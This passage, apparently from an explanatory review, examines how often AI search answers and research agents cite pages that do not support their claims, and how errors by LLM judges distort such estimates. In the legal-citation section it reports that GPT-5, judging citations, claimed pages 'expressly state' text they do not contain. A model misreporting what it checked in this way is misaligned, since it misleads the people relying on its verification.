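Most of these are disputes about how much a reader may infer, which the "according to" test leaves open. They also affect comparisons between judges. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, ranked second of nine before the cleaning and fifth after it. OpenAI's o1 moved from third to second, and its score rose from 72.7% to 85.4%. Much of o1's apparent error therefore came from problems with the labels.

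After the corrections, the number of "not attributable" labels fell from 869 to 693, while the number of "attributable" labels rose slightly, from 872 to 897. This suggests that human annotators label claims as unsupported too often. The selection method may exaggerate the effect, because people reviewed only cases in which a model had produced a good argument for the opposite label.

A larger comparison points the same way. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a long-running series of shared tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024, its trained assessors and GPT-4o judged the same answers from 45 RAG systems, checking each sentence against the first passage it cited. Thakur and colleagues report these verdicts on 6,742 pairs that the assessors judged without seeing the model's label:

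| Verdict | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

The assessors and GPT-4o agreed on 56% of the pairs. In the most common disagreement, which accounted for 15.1% of all pairs, the assessor marked a passage as giving no support and GPT-4o marked it as giving partial support. On another 14 topics, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before they decided, and agreement rose to 72%. The label may have helped them find text they would have missed, or they may have deferred to it.

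To find out who was right, another person rejudged 537 pairs on which the assessors and GPT-4o had disagreed. For pairs from the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors had often overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also sometimes rated a sentence fully supported when it had no basis in the passage, perhaps because they knew the subject. GPT-4o's errors included ignoring the end of a sentence and rating a passage as partial support when it shared the sentence's theme but supported none of it.

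So GPT-4o is likely to be too generous when a citation is on topic but does not support the claim, while a tired or hurried person may be too harsh. The rejudging favors GPT-4o, but only one person did it, and only for disputed pairs. A second language model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly, which could mean that both were right or that they share weaknesses.

Despite this disagreement, the assessors and GPT-4o ranked the 45 systems in a similar order, with a Kendall's τ above 0.79 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, again found strong agreement on rankings with GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, though results for individual questions still varied. A judge can therefore be good enough to determine which system cites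 better but unreliable for estimating how often each system fails. In the 2024 data, the share of pairs judged to have no support is nearly twice as high under one judge as under the other.

### The right case but the wrong page

Verma tested whether newer models notice when a source on the right subject lacks the needed support. The study takes real citations from two collections, US court opinions and legal briefs, and keeps only those that offer a case as direct support for a legal claim. It then corrupts some of them in three ways:

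- A random swap replaces the cited case with one from an unrelated document.
- A related swap replaces it with another case cited shortly before in the same opinion. The briefs lack the preceding text this needs.
- A page swap keeps the case and changes only the page number.

The model gets the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gives no page. It must judge whether the citation is "on point" and explain why. All the errors are constructed, so the results show how well models detect these particular errors, not how often lawyers or AI systems make them.

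Verma ran 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On court opinions, they caught 95–100% of random swaps, 74–93% of related swaps and 37–61% of page swaps. On briefs, they caught 93–100% of random swaps and 52–83% of page swaps. The results on briefs are weaker evidence because only 145 of the brief citations in the collection give a page, compared with 1,074 in the court opinions.

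The table gives results for six configurations on court opinions. The detection rate, which Verma calls recall, is the share of corrupted citations the judge flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of original citations it flags. The last two columns show results for a stricter prompt.

| Configuration | Random swaps detected | Page swaps detected | False alarms | Page swaps detected, strict prompt | False alarms, strict prompt |
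| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 66.3% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |

GPT-4o detected the most page swaps under the ordinary prompt, but it also flagged more than a third of the original citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely raised a false alarm but missed nearly two thirds of the page swaps. Extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering, improved GPT-5.4 on both measures. On briefs, GPT-5.4 detected 82% of page swaps with extended reasoning, up from 64%, with almost no change in false alarms. On court opinions, it still missed 40%.

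In one of Verma's examples of a missed page swap, an opinion quotes a securities case for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". The quotation is on page 364, but the corrupted citation gives page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and, in its explanation, quoted a sentence about context that is not on that page.

In about two thirds of the page swaps GPT-5 missed, its explanation asserted that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" the missing text. The model may have memorized well-known opinions during training and attributed to the page something from elsewhere in the case. Whatever the cause, a judge's explanation is poor evidence that it checked the page. Among the missed swaps where the paragraph contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page in 92% of cases, so an ordinary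 text search could have flagged many of them.

The stricter prompt tells the model to look for quoted words on the page, to separate topic from support, and not to claim that the page contains text it cannot find. Across the 14 configurations, detection of page swaps rose by 10–28 percentage points on court opinions and 7–36 points on briefs, but false alarms also rose by 1–25 points. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to reject citations in general, not better at distinguishing bad citations from good ones.

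The prompt seems to have done more than make the models reject extra citations at random, which would have shrunk the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. On court opinions, the gap grew for 13 of the 14 configurations. For Claude Opus 4.6, the detection rate rose 15 points while the false-alarm rate rose only one. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose gap shrank.

The human validation is small. Three legal analysts each labelled 23 citations from court opinions and 23 from briefs, including ten from each collection that all three labelled. All three agreed on nine of the ten shared citations from opinions and eight of the ten from briefs. On average, their labels matched the intended ones for 88% of citations from opinions and 84% from briefs, but one analyst matched only 70% on briefs. The analysts also had the full cited case, whereas a model judging a page citation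 was given only that page.

Some corrupted citations probably still support the claim by chance, and some original citations may have been wrong from the start. The scoring counts it as an error when a model correctly accepts the first kind or flags the second. Label errors on this scale make small differences between models hard to interpret, but they could not explain why the models miss 39–63% of page swaps in court opinions.

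Real misrepresentations may be easier or harder to catch than page swaps. In a side experiment, Verma replaced citations with cases that the originally cited opinion criticizes or distinguishes (explains why they do not apply). Under the ordinary prompt, the models caught 68–100% of these replacements, a higher rate than any model achieved on page swaps in court opinions, although Verma suggests that the replacements may be harder to detect. Each test set in this experiment had fewer than 40 citations.

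### From flagged citations to a failure rate

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 citations, 200 of them do not support their claims, and every failure resembles one of Verma's page swaps. The table applies the error rates that two model judges had on court opinions under the ordinary prompt.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad citations flagged | 73 | 121 |
| Bad citations missed | 127 | 79 |
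| Good citations flagged | 33 | 279 |
| Share of all citations flagged | 10.6% | 40.0% |

The true failure rate is 20% in both columns, but a study would report about 10% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and about 40% with GPT-4o. About 70% of the citations that Claude Opus 4.6 flags actually fail to support the claim, compared with 30% for GPT-4o.

It is possible to correct for this if the judge's error rates are known. Let *π* be the true failure rate, *f* the share of citations flagged, *r* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. Flags come from bad citations that the judge catches and good ones that it wrongly rejects:

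*f* = *πr* + (1 − *π*)*a*

Solving for the true rate gives:

*π* = (*f* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*)

For Claude Opus 4.6, this is (0.1058 − 0.041) / (0.365 − 0.041) = 0.20. For GPT-4o, it is (0.4004 − 0.349) / (0.606 − 0.349) = 0.20. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an equivalent formula for the share of correct answers, based on a 1978 result by Rogan and Gladen for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

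By the same algebra, the uncorrected flagged share equals the true rate only when *π* = *a* / (1 − *r* + *a*), which is about 6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47% for GPT-4o in this example. The flagged share is too high when the true rate is below that value and too low when it is above. A single judge can therefore overstate the failures of a very good system and understate those of a bad one, which makes the two look more alike than they are.

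### Limits of the correction

In practice nobody knows *r* and *a* exactly. Researchers have to estimate them from a calibration set, meaning citations that both people and the judge have labelled. If the set contains *m*₁ unsupported and *m*₂ supported citations, and the judge has checked *n* others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *π*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *π*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₂] / (*r* − *a*)²

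When a judge flags good citations almost as often as bad ones, *r* − *a* is small, and dividing by its square magnifies every uncertainty in the numerator. With 100 calibration examples of each kind and a very large *n*, the 95% margin around the 20% estimate is about 11 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 points for GPT-4o, which is too wide to be useful. If *r* is no higher than *a*, the judge is no better than chance and the correction fails.

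In an example from Lee and colleagues, a better judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 30% of the test answers, getting a 95% interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human labels. Choosing the mix of correct and incorrect examples according to the judge's error rates reduces the number of labels needed.

The citation errors in the calibration set also have to resemble those in the study. Suppose again that Claude Opus 4.6 flags 10.6% of citations. Correcting with its detection rate for page swaps gives a failure rate of 20%, while correcting with its 99.2% detection rate for random swaps gives about 7%. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains unbiased when the calibration and test sets differ in distribution, such as in their share of correct answers. But the judge's two error rates still have to be the same in both sets,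 and they will not be if one set has mostly off-topic sources and the other mostly subtle misstatements.

For the same reason, error rates measured on one AI system may not apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration set between models without justification. If one search engine copies its sources closely and another paraphrases them, a judge that relies on shared words may be more accurate for one than for the other. A small remaining bias can reverse the order of two nearly tied systems. The paper recommends that evaluators report the judge's accuracy on both kinds of example, with confidence intervals, and state whether they corrected the results.

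The correction also assumes the human labels are correct. If assessors overlook a supporting sentence, as some did at TREC, a judge that finds the sentence will appear to have missed a bad citation. The estimated detection rate is then too low, and the corrected failure rate moves towards the assessors' mistaken rate.

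## How often AI search answers cite pages that do not support them

In 2026, three research teams checked Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, against the pages they cite. One team counted 11% of claims as unsupported and another counted 33%. The third, which used medical questions, counted 53% of cited statements as unsupported. All three used automated judges, whose errors probably account for some of the spread. The teams also used different queries, gave the judges different amounts of text, and defined failure differently.

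### Medical answers in 2025

SourceCheckup automatically tests whether the sources a language model cites support its medical statements. Wu and colleagues introduced it in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Nature Communications, April 2025). According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), they found that the cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of responses from seven models. Even when OpenAI's GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements were unsupported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* also concludes from this work that an answer with valid links may not be fully supported, even when the model uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

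The two figures have different units. A response fails if one of its statements lacks support, so responses fail more often than statements do. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives the 50–90% range as a share of statements, but GPT-4o's 30% of statements is outside that range, so the range is probably a share of responses.

The models all date from before April 2025, and systems several generations newer have since replaced them. The results are therefore a better guide to AI search two years after the 2023 audit than to current products. In that audit, cited pages fully supported about half of sentences.

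### Trending searches on Google

In a much larger study, Xu and colleagues used software to enter 55,393 trending queries into Google Search from a US location between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and captured 7,583 overviews. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, an xAI model, split each overview into atomic claims, compared them with the text of the cited pages, and gave each claim one of five labels. The examples come from the study.

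| Label | Share of 98,020 claims | Claim in the overview | What the cited pages contain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | The same fact |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars are scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. | That end time for the 2025 ceremony, and the usual length of the show |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director. | The year 2023 on one page and 2024 on another |
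| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. | A plan to loop around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are available on AXS. | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

The last three labels add up to the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues call inconsistent. The Artemis and Coachella claims are typical on-topic failures because the cited pages are about the right mission and festival.

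Counting claims labeled "vague" as supported is generous. The Oscars claim would fail the "according to" test because it is about the schedule, and the only page that gives the end time is about the previous year's show. A reader could estimate a similar end time from the 2026 start time and the show's usual length, but that would be a prediction. If every vague claim counted as a failure, the rate would rise from 11.0% to 15.4%.

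The average overview contains 12.9 claims, so even a low failure rate per claim left 58% of overviews with at least one failing claim. The other 41.9% had none. If claims failed independently, only about 22% of overviews of average length would have none, so the failures seem to cluster in some overviews. In 205 overviews (2.7%), fewer than half of the claims had support.

Two annotators relabelled 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 for each label. They agreed with 98, including all 60 with the three failure labels, so the judge seems to raise few false alarms. The sample is much weaker evidence about failures the judge misses, because the annotators checked only 20 of the clear verdicts, which make up 85% of the data. If 5% of the claims labelled clear were unsupported, the overall failure rate would be about 15%. In 100 overviews, annotators also found 273 facts, about one in six, that Grok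 had not extracted in the first step, and nobody knows whether those had support.

The judge compared each claim with every page the overview cited, typically about eight, so a claim could pass even if its own link led to the wrong page. The 11% is therefore closer to the share of claims that no cited page supports than to the share whose own link fails to support them.

Other parts of the design push the failure rate up. The software did not download pages from social platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, so a claim supported only by a Reddit thread would count as omitted. Xu and colleagues calculate that the failure rate would fall to about 5.3% if social media pages supported every failing claim in the overviews that cite them. That assumption is extreme, so 5.3% is a lower limit on the rate after correcting for this problem alone.

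Live information causes a similar error. For weather searches, the overview gives the current temperature, but the cited page may show a different one by the time the software downloads it. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to this delay. They treat 9.6%, the combined rate for omitted and incorrect claims, as a ceiling on real failures. That ceiling is too low for a reader who checks one citation at a time, because some links are misplaced.

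### The analysis for The New York Times

The AI startup Oumi analyzed Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. The newspaper's article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that the overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links did not completely support them rose from 37% to 56%.

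*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI created to test language models. Software entered each question into Google and took a screenshot of the overview. GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with the known answer, and Oumi's own tool, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited sources supported each claim.

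Many links in AI Overviews point to a text fragment, a passage that the browser finds on the page and highlights. Oumi gave its judge these fragments instead of whole pages, and used only overviews in which every citation had a fragment that the software could find. This left 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3, of which 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were incorrect. Of the 1,472 correct overviews, 842 (57%) had at least one unsupported claim.

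One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google's AI overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. The overview cited three pages about the museum, none of which was good evidence for its answer. A Facebook post by Marley's daughter had photos of a visit but no opening date, a travel blog was inexact about the date, and the Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987.

Webb compares the two Gemini versions on only 158 questions, far fewer than the 4,326 searches. These are the questions for which Oumi could reliably obtain overviews and citations in both rounds. The 37% and 56% in that comparison are shares of all answers, including incorrect ones. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The margin of error on the 19-point rise is roughly 11 points, before allowing for mistakes by the judge. Support probably got worse on these questions, but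 the size of the drop is uncertain.

Reusing the same questions also helps less than it would with a stable product. In data from Xu and colleagues, when a query triggered overviews on successive dates, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the lists of sources overlapped little.

### Comparing 11% with 56%

The two headline numbers seem to conflict, but 11% is a share of claims and 56% is a share of answers.

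| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Trending searches | SimpleQA questions |
| Overviews checked | 7,491 | 1,609 |
| Average number of claims | 12.9 | 3.0 |
| Text given to the judge | All cited pages except social media | Cited fragments |
| Unsupported claims | 11% | 33% |
| Overviews with an unsupported claim | 58% | 57% of correct ones |

The similarity between the studies' results in the last row is largely a coincidence, because an overview in the first study had about four times as many chances to fail as one in the second. The failure rate per claim is three times as high in Oumi's analysis as in the other study.

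Part of this difference probably comes from the queries. More than half of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected from trending searches were about sports or entertainment, which news sites cover heavily. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA's creators kept questions that at least one AI model had failed, and designed the test for models without internet access. Fewer pages answer an obscure question, so the system has fewer good sources to cite.

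The judges also saw different evidence, so a claim supported only outside the highlighted fragment fails in Oumi's analysis but passes when the judge reads the whole page. Gemini may not have used the same evidence as either judge. Webb acknowledges that Google might give the model other parts of the page, or sources that the overview never lists.

Partial support may also be a cause. Xu and colleagues accept evidence that is broader or less precise than the claim. HallOumi++ has separate labels for claims that are "inferred" or an "embellishment", and Webb does not explain which of these count as supported. An overview also counts as not fully supported if any claim in it is unsupported, including background details that nobody asked about, even if it gives a correct date with a good citation.

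Counting vague claims as failures closes only about four points of the 22-point gap, so most of it must come from differences in the queries, the fragments and the judges. Running both methods on the same overviews would show how much each difference contributes.

### Google's objections and Oumi's interests

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the newspaper that Oumi's study "has serious holes". The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) quotes a longer statement in which Google objected that the study used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and did not reflect what people search for.

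The errors in SimpleQA matter more for accuracy than for support. A wrong answer key can make a correct overview look incorrect, but HallOumi++ compares claims with the cited text, not with the key. Wrong keys could still affect which answers are grouped as correct. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on a version Google corrected differ by no more than about three percentage points, which suggests that the errors did not change the accuracy figure much.

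The objection to AI judges is reasonable, but its strength depends on how often the judge is wrong. Webb reports that a person checked 25 correct overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. That is a small sample for a claim about thousands of verdicts, and an outside test of a related judge, discussed below, found many more errors.

Google's strongest point is about the queries. People rarely search for deliberately tricky trivia, and the failure rate per claim was much lower for trending searches. Oumi's figures are therefore a poor estimate for the average Google search. They are more relevant to someone looking up an obscure fact, who also has more reason to check the source.

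Oumi has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for building custom AI models, and Webb's article on the company's website promotes the platform and presents HallOumi as an example of what customers can build. A high failure rate makes such a checker look more useful. Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when it published the results, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis with the same judge. The numbers may still be right, but they deserve less weight than results from a judge that others can test.

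### Medical questions in September 2026

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used an older, public version of HallOumi to check Google's medical answers. From September 16 to 18, 2026, they submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them.

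Unlike Xu and colleagues, they tested each statement only against the pages linked to it. A statement was a paragraph or bullet point with its own group of citations, and it passed if the linked pages supported at least half of its factual sentences. Support on a page linked elsewhere therefore didn't count, but a bullet point with one supported sentence and one unsupported sentence would pass.

The judge could assess the citations for 12,175 of 24,060 statements, and it found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of those 12,175. Another 4,996 statements were factual claims with no citation, and most of the rest were headings or conversational text. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages said to do that.

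Human coders then checked 100 statements. The judge had accepted 51 of the 67 that they considered supported (76.1%) and rejected 30 of the other 33 (90.9%). It was therefore much more likely to reject a good citation than to accept a bad one. The researchers corrected for this with the Rogan–Gladen formula, here written for the rate of support:

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

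After correction for the judge's errors, cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Even at the upper end, nearly a third of cited statements would lack support. The interval is wide because the judge's error rates were estimated from only 100 human labels. Only one coder checked each statement, so the study does not measure how often people would disagree about them.

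Applying the same error rates to Oumi's result, in which HallOumi++ accepted 67% of claims, gives a corrected support rate of about 86%. That leaves 14% unsupported, close to what Xu and colleagues found, so judge errors alone could explain much of the gap between 33% and 11%. This is only an illustration, because HallOumi++ is a newer model, it judged shorter texts, and Webb reports far fewer errors for it.

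The medical result is hardest to reconcile with the health category in the study of trending searches, where 94.8% of claims passed, the highest share for any topic, though that category had only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their questions were harder and the studies used different judges. Difficulty seems to explain only a little, because support in their data was 52.2% for the least complex questions, 46.3% for the most complex, and 49.9% for short, single-turn questions. A more likely cause is the rule for which pages count as support. If Google often puts a link beside the wrong paragraph, testing each link will find many failures that testing the whole source list misses.

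How well the citations supported an overview also had almost no relationship with its medical quality in this sample. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness, and the correlation between those grades and the rate of support was 0.01. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points). One explanation from Agnoli and colleagues is that Gemini may write much of the answer from what it learned in training.

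### Credible sources and supported claims

Xu and colleagues find that the credibility of an AI overview's sources is largely independent of whether they support its claims, so a search company could not fix bad citations just by favoring respected websites. For example, an article in a respected newspaper may not contain the information a claim needs, even when an obscure blog does.

There is a slight pattern across topics. Overviews about science, health and politics cited sites with higher credibility scores than those about shopping and technology, and more of their claims had support, even after the researchers removed searches for live information. The researchers suggest that claims are more often supported on topics with more authoritative text available. Good coverage of a topic could raise both credibility scores and support without either causing the other.

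Chat assistants also differ on the two measures. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them in the second half of 2025. The researchers asked about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine, and worded the prompt for each claim in six ways. Some prompts presented the user as wanting to check the claim, and others as believing it. A version of Meta's Llama 3.3 then judged whether the cited pages supported each factual claim in the answers.

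| Assistant | Credible sources | Supported claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 84.5% |

Perplexity was best on both measures, but GPT-5 had the lowest share of credible sources and the second-highest share of supported claims. Qwen Chat did better on source credibility than on support. Four systems are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that a ranking by source quality can differ from a ranking by support. Vykopal and colleagues checked text without its own citation against all of the answer's sources, so these support rates are probably somewhat high, for the same reason that the 11% for AI Overviews is low.

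Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews cite better sources than ordinary search results do. Xu and colleagues rated whole websites and found that those in overviews had higher credibility scores than those on the first page of results, although one of three alternative scores showed no significant difference. For medical questions, Agnoli and colleagues rated individual pages and found that those in overviews did slightly worse than the top five results on four of six criteria, such as whether a page identifies a qualified author or reviewer. Neither kind of rating involves comparing a page with the claim that cites it.

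A small study found that the quality of the sources ChatGPT cites can improve much faster than their support for its claims. Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT-4o in December 2024 and to ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, and asked for references after each answer. Two human reviewers then compared every source with the claims it was meant to support.

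| | December 2024 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-quality sources | 77.4% | 96.9% |
| Sources with full support | 80.1% | 86.4% |
| Sources with partial support | 19.9% | 11.0% |
| Sources with no support | 0% | 2.6% |

Source quality clearly rose, but the rise in full support was only borderline statistically significant (P = 0.050). The reviewers found no fabricated references in either year. Because the model supplied its sources only after writing the answer, the rates may differ from those of a system that cites as it writes.

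Six sources in the 2026 answers gave no support at all. ChatGPT cited one of them, a study that compared two doses of radiotherapy, for a comparison between radiotherapy and surveillance. It cited another, a US Food and Drug Administration page on regulating reproductive tissue and screening donors, for where patients can find sperm banks and fertility services.

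## How often research agents and professional tools cite sources that do not support them

A Google overview makes about a dozen claims. A deep research agent may run a hundred searches for one question and write a report with more than a hundred statements, so it has many more chances to attach a real link to a statement that the linked page does not support.

### Scoring relevance and support separately

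*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimate so far of how often agents cite sources that are on topic but do not support the claim. It scores relevance and support separately, because a single support score cannot show whether the failing citations were on topic.

The researchers, who work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, had 14 language models search the web and write reports with links. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test about facts that are hard to find online. Software then split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with its links, and downloaded the linked pages. Every pair got three yes-or-no scores:

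- Link Works: the page opens.
- Relevant Content: a language model judges that the page is on the same topic as the sentence.
- Fact Check: a language model judges that the page supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The pair fails if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them uncertain.

The table gives the results for the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The last column is relevance minus support.

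| Model | Relevant | Supported | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% | 33.5 |
| Codex | 91.9% | 54.1% | 37.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% | 22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 58.7% | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3% | 51.8% | 36.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7 |
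| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 45.2% | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2 |

If both judges scored the same pairs, subtracting the supported share from the relevant share gives the minimum share of pairs that were on topic but unsupported. This minimum ranged from 19% to 49% across models. The actual share would be larger if the support judge accepted some pairs that the relevance judge rejected. Between 4% and 19% of pairs failed the relevance test, and for every model this was fewer than were on topic but unsupported.

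Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower on support than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three models with downloadable weights scored lower on relevance (61–69%) and mostly lower on support (24–51%), but they produced valid citations for only 17–40% of questions, so their scores are based on few reports.

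The paper reports using 130 questions, but the success rates in its results, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are multiples of one thirtieth, which 130 questions can't produce. Each model probably answered about 30 questions. The number of citations is still large, with 2,159 link checks for GPT-5.4 alone. The judge is a bigger worry. People reviewed 50–100 of its verdicts to calibrate it, but the paper reports no error rates from that review, so nobody can correct these figures as Agnoli and colleagues corrected theirs for medical overviews.

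### Support and the number of searches

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) for two of the models. Support fell as the limit rose, while relevance hardly changed.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: relevant | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: relevant | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
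| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

The paper's abstract describes this as an average drop of about 42%, which is the mean of two falls in percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. In relative terms, GPT-5.4's support rate fell by 79% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 28%.

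GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150. The result therefore depends heavily on the first and last rows, and the paper does not give the number of reports or citations for any row.

The percentages put lower limits on the number of pairs checked. For GPT-5.4, the smallest count that produces 78.6% at 2 calls is 11 of 14, and the smallest that fits all three of its scores at 150 calls is 20 supported pairs of 120. For Claude Opus 4.6, the smallest counts are 4 of 5 at 2 calls and 11 of 19 at 150. Multiples of these counts would fit too. If the smallest counts are the real ones, the 95% intervals for GPT-5.4 are 52–92% at 2 calls and 11–24% at 150, which is a clear fall. For Claude Opus 4.6, they are 38–96% and 36–77%, so the apparent decline could be chance, although support fell at every step except from 50 to 70 calls.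 The true uncertainty is larger because sentences from the same report tend to succeed or fail together.

GPT-5.4's score in the main comparison is another reason for caution. The models from the three large companies made 73–211 tool calls there, yet GPT-5.4's support was 47.7%, higher than in any row of this experiment except the first. The experiment may have used harder questions, or too few of them.

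### How the scoring could produce the same pattern

Some of the gap between relevance and support may come from how Onweller and colleagues match links to sentences. When a link is at the end of a passage, their software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Like the paragraph rule described earlier, this can count uncited sentences as miscited. For example, if a passage has four sentences about a drug and only the last comes from the linked trial report, relevance is 100% but support is 25%.

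If a higher limit leads an agent to write longer passages between links, this rule would lower support without affecting relevance. The software also checks each link separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages fails both checks. Agents that read more pages probably write more such sentences.

The amount of text the judges saw may also matter. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words. The paper states no such limit for the support judge, but it describes giving both judges the same stored page text. Eight hundred words are usually enough to identify a topic but often too few to find a particular number in a long report, so if the limit applied to both judges, many of the failures could be false. More searching might then seem harmful simply because it led to longer documents.

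Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read many pages confuses which fact came from which page. This is plausible and would explain why the links stay on topic. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of overload, because a higher limit on tool calls changes the report as well as the amount of text in the model's input. A report based on two searches may contain mostly general statements that many pages support, while one based on 150 may contain many figures that are each supported by only one page. A cleaner test would keep the claims and their supporting pages fixed, and add only pages that the answer does not need.

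The paper also finds that citations support their claims less often when they come from providers whose models cite more. This is weak evidence of a link, because the comparison covers only three providers and they differ in many other ways.

None of these problems is likely to account for the whole gap between relevance and support, which measured at least 19 points for each of the 11 models. The gap's true size is much less certain, as is how much of it comes from extra searching.

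### Search modes and deep research modes

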